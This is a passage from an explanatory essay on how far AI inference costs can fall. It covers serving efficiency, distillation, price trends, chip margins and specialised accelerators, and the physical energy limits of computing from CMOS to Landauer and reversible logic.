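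Utilisation, the share of achievable arithmetic actually used, gives a rough idea of how much serving could improve. In Erdil's model, generating text with the 16-bit Llama 3 70B at a sensible balance of speed and cost uses about 17%, while prompt processing probably reaches 50% or more. Raising generation to 50% would cut its cost to about a third, and 100%, the upper limit, would cut it to about a sixth. Much of that gain would require users to accept slower answers, unless chips built for inference change the trade-off.

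### Smaller models

In distillation, a small student model can learn from the probabilities a large teacher model assigns to every possible next token, or just from the teacher's written answers. Either way, it gets more useful examples than raw web text provides. A student with a tenth of the teacher's active parameters needs a tenth of the arithmetic per token. Erdil finds that the speed of dense models falls roughly with the square root of their size, so a model a tenth the size could write about three times as fast.

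However, distillation requires a more capable model to learn from. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models below some size probably can't be capable agents, no matter how they are trained.

Better data and training methods also make small models more capable. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure this as capability density:

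density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ actual parameters

To find the numerator, the researchers trained small reference models, then fitted how loss falls with size and how benchmark scores rise as loss falls. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes an update covering 51 models up to April 2025, which found a doubling time of 3.5 months, or nearly 11× growth a year.

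This rate probably overstates the efficiency gain. The calculation assumes that the reference model trains on a trillion tokens, and many recent small models have trained on far more. Part of their higher density therefore comes from extra training compute, which makes sense for a heavily used model but raises the training cost. The trend also includes only the record holders on five familiar benchmarks, which developers may have trained for. Xiao and colleagues found that pruned and distilled models usually had lower density than the originals, so compression did not drive the trend.

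Density doesn't seem to rise at all for factual knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year a particular university was founded. Across 100 open models, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size. A model has to store dates because it can't work them out the way it can work out a sum. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found many ambiguous questions, as well as serious problems with Li's estimates of the size of closed models. But they found the same lack of progress on facts in every check they made. They also pointed out that the densing law was never meant to cover factual recall.

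This limits how small a knowledgeable model can be more than it limits how far the cost of running it can fall. Li found that knowledge depends more on total parameters than on active ones, so a mixture-of-experts model can store many facts while doing little arithmetic per token. A small model could also look facts up.

### What has happened to prices

Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching an older model's performance fell between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the model and the benchmark. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of hard science questions fell 40× a year, from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 for Microsoft's Phi 4 in December 2024. Epoch AI has since warned that these figures don't account for the longer answers of reasoning models and are unusually easy to distort by training models for benchmarks.

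*The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running an entire benchmark, which accounts for longer answers. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of achieving the same score between April 2024 and November 2025 fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9).

The researchers also tried to separate efficiency from profit margins. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to its cost. They treated the price fall for open models as technical progress and attributed any additional fall across all models to shrinking margins. They then divided the open-model price fall by the fall in hardware prices to get the algorithms' share, which here includes better data, distillation and serving software.

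| Yearly fall in cost | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Lower margins | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The algorithms' share is almost the same for both benchmarks, and most of the difference between them comes from margins. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 1.49× a year. Using that figure would lower the algorithms' share only slightly, to about 3.1×.

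The estimate is less reliable than the agreement suggests. The 90% intervals for the algorithms' share run from about 1.5× to 7×, and the estimate depends on including only the best-value models. When every open model was included, the hardware-adjusted cost of answering science questions didn't clearly fall. Progress also varied with quality, with costs falling 31× a year for the highest scores and 1.7× for the lowest.

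### Cheaper tokens or thinner margins in 2026?

The price of a token depends on three things:

price per token = chip cost per hour ÷ tokens per chip-hour × markup

Serving a model becomes more efficient only when each chip produces more tokens per hour, and the price cuts of 2026 were often too sudden for this to explain them fully. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Luna in June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% five weeks later. If the markup had stayed the same, each chip would have had to produce five times as many tokens. Algorithms improving at 3× a year would take about a year and a half to deliver that gain. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have offered less quality for its price than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so competition is the more likely reason.

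DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% in May. In the Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), an unnamed industry insider said that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity. If that is right, the prices barely cover the cost of the chips, and further cuts on that scale would require efficiency gains or subsidies.

Average prices are even harder to interpret. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), the average price weighted by use fell 39% in one month, while token use rose 79% and spending rose 8%. Such an average also falls when users switch to cheaper models, even if no price changes. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell over the year while chip rents rose. Cheaper chip rental can't explain that fall, but the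 indexes don't separate better efficiency from lower markups or a different mix of models.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of cheap models halves every 1.1 years, a 1.9× drop per year, while flagship prices show no clear trend. The drop for cheap models is much slower than the 5× to 10× above because Du compares price tiers rather than fixed capabilities. Developers have used much of the efficiency gain to offer better models at similar prices.

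### Spending the savings on longer reasoning

Cheaper tokens can also make models more capable, because the same budget lets a reasoning model work for longer or try several approaches. Epoch AI found that, among models with the best available trade-offs between speed and accuracy, those with half the error rate were typically 2 to 6 times slower. If cost rises in proportion to running time, a tenfold fall in token prices would allow errors to be cut to about 10% to 40% of their former level for the same money. This is a rough estimate, since the finding compares different models.

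Making models cheaper to run also makes reinforcement learning cheaper. In Reflection's training of Beam, about 80% of the chips were generating attempts at problems. Making that generation three times cheaper would cut the total cost by about half, allowing roughly twice as much reinforcement learning on the same budget. Since no user is waiting for the attempts, developers can use large batches, which are slower but cheaper.

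But longer reasoning can cancel the savings. If tokens become five times cheaper and a model uses ten times as many, the task costs twice as much. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3× to 18× a year. On science questions, overall performance improved about twice as fast as performance at a fixed cost. On mathematics and software tasks, it improved only 12 to 14% faster. Agents raise costs further because one task can take 20 to 100 calls to the model, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*.

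Toby Ord has argued that this burden will last because reinforcement learning mostly helps models make use of longer outputs, and developers can't spread the cost of those outputs over many users as they can with training. Epoch AI accepts much of the argument but replies that the cost of any given capability soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, or roughly 5× a year. Most of the cost of a new capability may therefore be temporary, though users who always want the best model will keep paying it.

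## What can specialised chips add?

The cheapest AI-only chips offer about 2.6 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the average AI chip, but much of that difference comes from the seller's profit margin. Most developers use GPUs (graphics processing units), programmable chips such as Nvidia's H100, which already contain circuits built for matrix multiplication, so specialising the arithmetic further would save little. Memory now costs more than arithmetic, and designs that avoid this cost either have less memory capacity or restrict the user's ability to change models.

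### How fast arithmetic gets cheaper

The 1.49× yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar is Epoch AI's August 2026 estimate for chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Its 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, which also averages 49% a year. Five more years at that rate would give about 7 times as much arithmetic per dollar, or 5 to 13 times at the ends of the interval.

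Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is a chip's rated operations per second multiplied by their precision in bits. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits and 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits, and both give 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. Doubling the speed by halving the precision therefore leaves the measure unchanged, so the trend mostly excludes the precision gains covered earlier.

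A chip's score does rise if its speed more than doubles when the number of bits is halved. The GB300 is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, so its score is 1.5 times as high at 4 bits. Epoch AI apparently used the 4-bit speed, since it lists the GB300 as having 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200, which is slightly faster at 16 bits. If so, a developer working in 8 or 16 bits gets only about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar from a GB300 as from an H100, not the 2.3 times that Epoch AI lists. The estimate also relies on rated speeds and leaves out servers, networks and electricity.

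### What specialisation saves

A processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction, fetch the numbers it needs and do the arithmetic. Nvidia's chief scientist gives an extreme case in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023). An ordinary processor core can spend 250 picojoules on an instruction to add two 16-bit integers, although the addition itself takes 0.032 picojoules.

On a GPU the overhead is about 30 picojoules per instruction. For a single 16-bit multiplication and addition, which takes 1.5 picojoules, that is 20 times the useful energy. But a matrix instruction does a whole block of multiplications at once, using 110 picojoules for the arithmetic, and the overhead is still 30. Removing the overhead entirely would then save only about a fifth of the energy. (The figures come from an old manufacturing process, so the ratios matter more than the absolute values.)

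Moving data also takes a lot of energy. Reading a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules in Dally's figures, compared with 5 from a small memory next to the arithmetic units and 3.7 to multiply two such numbers. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) reduce the energy spent on moving data with a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that holds the weights in place while the other numbers pass from cell to cell. In a 256 × 256 array, each incoming number is used in 256 multiplications before it leaves the grid. Simpler control also leaves more of the chip's area for multipliers.

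GPUs gained much of the efficiency of specialised chips when Nvidia added matrix instructions. Slides from Stanford's CS348K course (2024) compare the V100, a GPU with these instructions, with a dedicated deep-learning unit that Nvidia built for cars. The dedicated unit was only about twice as efficient, partly because it saved energy on multiplications by zero.

Past gains may also be hard to repeat. Dally divides a roughly 1,000-fold rise in Nvidia's single-chip inference speed over ten years into 16× from number formats, 12.5× from more complex instructions, 2× from sparsity and 2.5× from better manufacturing. Number formats can be halved only a few more times, instruction overhead is already small, and most training runs can't use the sparsity. Better manufacturing alone contributed about 10% a year, so sustaining 49% a year will also require other changes, such as cheaper packaging or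 lower margins.

### TPUs, Trainium and the seller's margin

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. By late 2025 these offered far more rated performance per dollar than Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Margin included in the price |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | Nvidia's |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 | Nvidia's |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | Nvidia's |
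| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | Manufacturing partners' only |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | Manufacturing partners' only |

The TPU v6e delivers 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, compared with a market average of 1.4 × 10¹². The GB300 is almost exactly at that average, so it can represent the market.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts Nvidia's margin on the B200, a chip of the same generation as the GB300, at about 80%, so buyers pay about five times the manufacturing cost. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, whose margin Epoch AI assumes is 50 to 65%, so Google would pay 2 to 2.9 times the manufacturing cost. If Nvidia charged Broadcom's margin on the GB300, a dollar would buy 1.75 to 2.5 times as much. That would bring the GB300 to between 2.5 and 3.5 × 10¹², leaving a gap of at most about 1.5× attributable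 to engineering.

The remaining gap is larger, about 1.5× to 2.2×, for work in 8 or 16 bits, where the GB300's fast 4-bit circuits don't help. Part of it exists because the TPU v6e has a cheaper specification, with about 32 gigabytes of memory against 192 for the B200. Memory makes up nearly half the B200's manufacturing cost. Epoch AI also points out that Nvidia's actual margins are probably below 80%, because Nvidia sells many chips inside larger systems at lower margins. The split between margin and engineering is therefore rough, but margin seems to account for at least as much of the gap. Lower margins would save buyers money but wouldn't increase the amount of arithmetic a given number of chips can do.

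A chip's rated speed per dollar doesn't show what a token costs. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports the first outside test of Ironwood, Google's newer TPU. The test used software that Google had helped tune, and ran an open model with 397 billion parameters in 8 bits. At 100 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens cost about $0.18 on Ironwood, $0.22 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.28 on its B300.

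At 20 tokens per second, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 but only 5% more per chip, so nearly all of its advantage came from a lower hourly cost. Nvidia stays ahead when its chips use 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks. At medium response times, a GB300 system that processed prompts and generated answers on separate chips gave about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood, which wasn't yet using that method. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports Google's claim that an Ironwood chip costs it 44% less to own and run than a GB200 server. The table's figure for Trainium2 is based on Amazon's procurement costs and the chip's rated speed, not on a test of this kind.

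TPUs allow less freedom in model design than GPUs. If a matrix is narrower than the TPU's array, the rest of the array multiplies zeros. Ironwood's array is 256 wide, so a model whose attention heads have 128 dimensions can use at most half of it for the matrix multiplications in attention, and one with 64 dimensions can use at most a quarter. Nvidia's GPUs work on smaller blocks, so they lose little capacity this way. The restriction hasn't deterred large buyers. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, with as much combined computing power as 2 million H100s.

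### Memory on the chip, or a model in the chip

Generation for a few users is limited by memory bandwidth, so reading the weights faster helps more than faster arithmetic. Groq and Cerebras built chips that keep the weights in SRAM, a fast kind of memory on the processor. Cerebras's chip is 57 times the size of an H100 and holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM. In *Cerebras Inference*, Willison (2024) reports getting 1,833 tokens per second from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in the company's public demonstration, in line with Cerebras's claim of 1,800.

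The drawback is limited memory capacity. At 4 bits per parameter, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill 32 of Cerebras's chips even without any context. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) notes that language models soon outgrew on-chip memory and that both companies later had to add external memory. Ma and Patterson work for Google, a competitor, but the arithmetic above supports their point about capacity.

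Larger chipmakers still see a use for such chips alongside GPUs. Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology in December 2025 and has since announced a Groq-based processor, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026).

Etched, another start-up, went further in 2024 by announcing Sohu, a chip that could run only Transformers. It claimed more than 500,000 tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter model and said the chip was about ten times faster and cheaper than Nvidia's B200. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes newer systems that rely instead on arithmetic circuits running at less than half the usual voltage and a mix of on-chip and external memory. The company says these systems can sustain over 80% of their peak speed on large mixtures of experts. According to eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026), Etched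 had released no third-party benchmarks by July 2026. It has since delivered a system to the trading firm Jane Street.

Taalas gives up the most flexibility. Its HC1 chip has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its transistors, so it never has to fetch them from memory, but it can't run any other model. The company claims 17,000 tokens per second for one user. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports that the online demonstration displayed 15,000 to 16,000 when tried with typical questions. For the same model, The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras and 600 on Groq.

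That speed is real, but it doesn't reduce the cost per token by the same factor. Taalas says the HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 and uses a tenth of the power. This implies 233 tokens per second for the H200, close to the roughly 210 that an older H100 could generate for a single user with 16-bit weights. A GPU can serve many users at once, so its cost per token is much lower than the comparison suggests. The HC1 also stores its weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, and *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as calling this aggressive. The HC1's planned successor would hold about 20 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need around 50 chips.

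### The memory bottleneck

Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic in Google's TPUs. From the TPU v2 in 2017 to Ironwood in 2025, peak arithmetic speed per chip rose 100-fold, or 50-fold comparing both at 16 bits, while memory capacity and bandwidth rose about tenfold. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the full specifications. To keep its 16-bit arithmetic units busy, the TPU v2 had to perform 66 FLOP per byte fetched from memory, and Ironwood has to perform 316. A service generating text therefore has to process nearly five times as many tokens together to use the whole chip. On-chip memory grew even more slowly, from 32 to 128 megabytes, because SRAM cells have not shrunk as fast as arithmetic circuits.

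Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Taller stacks are harder to make, and Ma and Patterson found that HBM's price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. Ordinary memory became nearly 50% cheaper between 2022 and 2025. In 2026 the prices of all kinds of memory jumped because demand was higher than expected. Quadrupling the capacity of a single memory chip used to take three to six years and now takes more than ten.

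According to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026), memory's share of those costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the share for logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at about 13%. Even if a better design made the logic dies free, component costs would fall by only about an eighth. Epoch AI also reports that Microsoft expected higher component prices to account for about $25 billion of its $190 billion in capital spending.

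Ma and Patterson suggest several ways round the problem. High-bandwidth flash would hold about ten times as much data per stack as HBM at a similar bandwidth. But reads take much longer to start, and repeated writing wears it out, so it would suit the fixed weights of a finished model better than training or the key-value cache. Putting the processor directly under the memory could cut the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three, though heat is harder to remove from a stack. Neither approach removes the need for trade-offs, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* argues that no single design dominates because designs trade bandwidth against capacity, and specialisation against flexibility.

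### When the chip outlives the architecture

A chip takes two to three years to design, make and install, and by then developers may want to run something else. When Google introduced the TPU v2 in 2017, the Transformer was not yet in production use. Transformers made up 21% of Google's production workload within 15 months of the paper that introduced them, and 74% of its TPU training workload by 2026. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs almost disappeared. Jouppi and colleagues report that the TPU's basic layout stayed the same throughout, which makes sense because both kinds of network consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

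They helped design the TPU, and they acknowledge that not every accelerator has lasted as well. The change of direction at Etched, the company that committed most openly to one architecture, is more telling. Its 2024 chip couldn't run recurrent networks, but by 2026 leading open models such as Kimi K3 used linear attention, a recurrent method, in most of their layers. Etched now describes its hardware as "architecture-agnostic" and says it runs Mamba, a design without attention, according to StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $300M at a $10.3 Billion Valuation* (2026).

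A hardwired model becomes outdated even faster, because it can't benefit from better training or a better design. Suppose such a chip generates tokens at a tenth of a GPU's cost. GPUs improve by 1.49× a year, and better algorithms recently cut the cost of reaching a given score on science questions by about 3.2× a year. At those rates, new models on new GPUs would catch up after ln 10 / ln(1.49 × 3.2), or about 1.5 years. When Taalas announced the HC1, the model hardwired into it, Llama 3.1 8B, was 19 months old.

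Taalas says it can shorten the delay by changing only two of the chip's more than 100 layers for each new model, so a new version takes about two months. AMD, Nvidia's main GPU rival, agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and plans to use its chips alongside GPUs. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can adapt to new models (Kwon, 2026, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*). Hardwired chips look most useful for small, widely used models that don't need frequent updates.

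## What do the laws of physics allow?

The clearest physical limits on computing concern energy. A data centre with a fixed power supply can do only as much arithmetic as its chips' energy efficiency allows:

FLOP/s = watts reaching the chips × FLOP per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so once a site uses all its available power, adding chips doesn't help, and the site can do more operations per second only by doing more operations per joule.

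Power isn't yet the main cost of AI. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, argues that energy is cheap compared with hardware, so operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* calls power an inescapable constraint, but Nvidia has an interest in saying so. Still, AI has relied on rapidly growing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the largest site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3× a year, while hardware efficiency has improved by only about 1.4× a year. If power stopped growing, any further gains would have to come from efficiency.

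GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI data centres, and the rest goes to cooling, networks and other equipment. If all the power went to the GPUs, they could do 2.5 times as much arithmetic, but they need some of the other equipment to work.

### The trend in FLOP per joule

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the usual estimate, which is for 16-bit arithmetic. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that energy per 16-bit operation falls by 31% a year. This is a 1.45× annual gain in efficiency, close to Epoch AI's 1.4×. Progress has been uneven, with an 11-fold gain from 2016 to 2020 and a 2.9-fold gain from 2020 to 2024. A trillion operations took 14.1 joules on Nvidia's P100 in 2016, 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. For whole AI supercomputers, including the data centre's own power needs, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*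 (2025) found a gain of 1.34× a year.

Nvidia's current chip, Rubin, shows that recent efficiency gains come from using lower-precision numbers. Nvidia rates it at 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 4-bit numbers and 4 × 10¹⁵ for 16-bit numbers. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that it draws up to 2,300 watts, or 1,800 in a more efficient setting. At 2,300 watts, it performs 1.5 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule but only 1.7 × 10¹² 16-bit operations, fewer than the B200's 2.3 × 10¹². Even at 1,800 watts, its 16-bit efficiency would be no better than the B200's.

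At 4-bit precision, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 and draws roughly twice the power. That is an efficiency gain of 1.5× to 2.1× in about two years, or 1.2× to 1.5× a year, depending on which power rating is used for Nvidia's previous generation. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) consider it implausible that gains from using fewer bits can continue, so the trend at a fixed precision is the better guide to the future.

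### How far ordinary chips could go

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many 4-bit operations per joule this technology could ever deliver. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

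One estimate assumes that each transistor switch takes between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation, so the minimum is 30 switches per operation. Control circuits and other overheads could raise this to 3,000.

The estimate for wires assumes that each switch charges one wire, between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long, at 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Today's chips use about 0.7 volts. Voltage matters most because the energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, but transistors become unreliable when the voltage is too low.

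The model leaves out leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they aren't switching, because it would waste only about 0.01 watts across 80 billion modern transistors.

With the middle value of every range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which gives roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The paper's estimate is instead the geometric mean from many random draws across all the ranges, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. It is lower because the larger of the two energies dominates the total whenever they differ. At that efficiency, each operation uses about 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules).

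To compare this ceiling with the H100, which delivers 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, Ho and colleagues converted it from 4-bit to 16-bit operations. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as a multiplier's area does. A 16-bit operation then uses as much energy as sixteen 4-bit ones, so the ceiling falls to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule and the remaining gain over the H100 is 207×. They summarise the range as 50× to 1000×, which is about one standard deviation either way.

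The square rule suits multipliers, but the energy for moving numbers grows roughly in proportion to their length. A proportional conversion would raise the H100's remaining gain to about 840×. The choice matters for Rubin too, here at 2,300 watts:

| Precision | Rubin, operations per joule | Remaining gain, square rule | Remaining gain, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310× | 310× |
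| 8 bits | 7.6 × 10¹² | 150× | 310× |
| 16 bits | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170× | 680× |

The 4-bit comparison is the most reliable because it needs no conversion. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 60× to 1,500×.

The 310× figure is probably too high, because the wire estimate covers only distances within an arithmetic unit. It leaves out the energy needed to move data to and from external memory, which is about 5 picojoules per bit, or 20 picojoules (20,000 femtojoules) for a 4-bit number. Rubin uses that much energy for 300 operations, but a chip at the CMOS ceiling could do 95,000 operations with it. Unless memory improves as well, such a chip would spend nearly all its energy fetching data.

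The industry's own roadmap also projects only modest changes, with voltage falling to 0.6 volts and the spacing between transistors shrinking from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Together, these changes would cut wire energy by a factor of about 1.7.

However, some published energy floors have turned out to be too pessimistic. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the CMOS floor at around 100 femtojoules per operation, but Rubin's 4-bit rating already works out to 66 femtojoules.

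### The Landauer limit

A more basic limit applies to any machine that erases information, whatever its parts. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls to zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that requires releasing heat of at least

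E = kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which allows about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) warns against comparing that number directly with FLOP per joule, since each FLOP involves many bit operations.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly converts bit erasures into FLOP. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses 8 bits. Rounding up to ten erasures per operation gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought compares this with about 10¹³ for chips at the time and finds room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains.

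That baseline was somewhat high for 8-bit arithmetic, since the B200 performs only about 4.5 × 10¹² operations per joule at that precision. But it is close to Rubin's 7.6 × 10¹², and using Rubin as the baseline gives 6.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4 million.

The assumption of ten erasures is weaker. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues note in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* that common logic gates lose about one bit per use when their inputs are random. A simple 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates, one for each pair of bits, and dozens of adders, so it probably erases more than 100 bits. Erasing only ten would require a circuit that recovers most of its intermediate results instead of discarding them.

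### Why real switches need more

A switch that used only the Landauer minimum, kT ln 2, would be useless because random thermal motion could flip it. The chance of an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier holding the bit in place, so a barrier of kT ln 2 gives an error chance of about one half.

Rubin has 336 billion transistors and a clock speed of 2.38 gigahertz. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip performs about 8 × 10¹⁹ switching operations a second. Limiting errors to one a day then requires an energy barrier of 57 kT, or 83 times the Landauer limit. Tolerating one error a second would lower the barrier only to 46 kT. Ho and colleagues likewise allow one to two orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit for reliability.

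Faster computation also takes more energy. Experiments have come close to the minimum energy only by erasing bits slowly. Boyd, Patra and Jarzynski (2018), in *Shortcuts to Thermodynamic Computing*, show that the extra energy is proportional to the rate of computation. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) finds that better control of the erasure can cut the energy needed for fast erasure by about a factor of ten, but some extra energy is still required.

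*A Cost / Speed / Reliability Trade-off to Erasing* (2014) combines both requirements. If a bit stays reliable for a time τᵣ and the device erases it in a much shorter time τₑ, the cost is at least about

½ ln(2τᵣ/τₑ) × kT

For a bit that lasts ten years and takes a nanosecond to erase, this is about 20 kT, or 30 times the Landauer minimum.

### Analog and optical computing

Analog in-memory computing avoids fetching weights by doing the arithmetic where they are stored. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up, so an array of cells multiplies a vector by a whole matrix in one step.

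The main overhead is converting signals between digital and analog form. Suppose each conversion takes 1 picojoule. A 256 × 256 array needs 512 conversions for about 131,000 operations, or 4 femtojoules per operation. A 16 × 16 array needs 63 femtojoules per operation, about the same as Rubin's total at 4 bits. Larger arrays use less conversion energy per operation, but they also add up noise from more cells. Where thermal noise limits accuracy, each extra bit of accuracy takes about four times the energy.

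Optical computing performs the multiplications with light, which loses little energy in transit. But memory and most other steps remain electronic, so signals have to pass from electricity to light and back. Noise in the lasers and detectors also limits precision.

*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for technologies beyond digital CMOS. Rubin's 4-bit rating is already within that range, so a new technology would offer a large gain only if it reached the lower end, counting the energy used by all conversions.

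### Superconducting logic

Superconducting circuits have no electrical resistance and can switch with extremely little energy. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an 8-bit adder that dissipated 24 kT per junction, the superconducting counterpart of a transistor. At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, that is 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about half the Landauer limit at room temperature. (The limit itself is much lower in the cold.)

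Cooling offsets much of the advantage. Even an ideal refrigerator needs 70 joules to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones need several hundred or more. At 500 joules per joule removed, the adder's total energy use rises to 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per junction, still less than a hundredth of the lowest figure Ho and colleagues list for switching a current CMOS gate. Other superconducting designs use more energy. An 18-gigahertz circuit from 2012 used 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per bit, which the same cooling would raise to 2 femtojoules, well within the range of ordinary gates. An adder is also much simpler than an AI chip, which needs large amounts of fast memory.

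### Reversible computing

Ordinary chips charge a circuit abruptly and then lose the stored energy as heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so it can recover and reuse much of that energy. Reversible logic also keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so it erases nothing and the Landauer limit doesn't apply to it.

Vaire, a London start-up, has built a test chip called Ice River that combines both ideas. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder, which is consistent with the 30% saving, and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team deliberately kept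 the logic simple and unoptimised, so the next chip may do better. FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates of efficiency gains of up to 4,000×.

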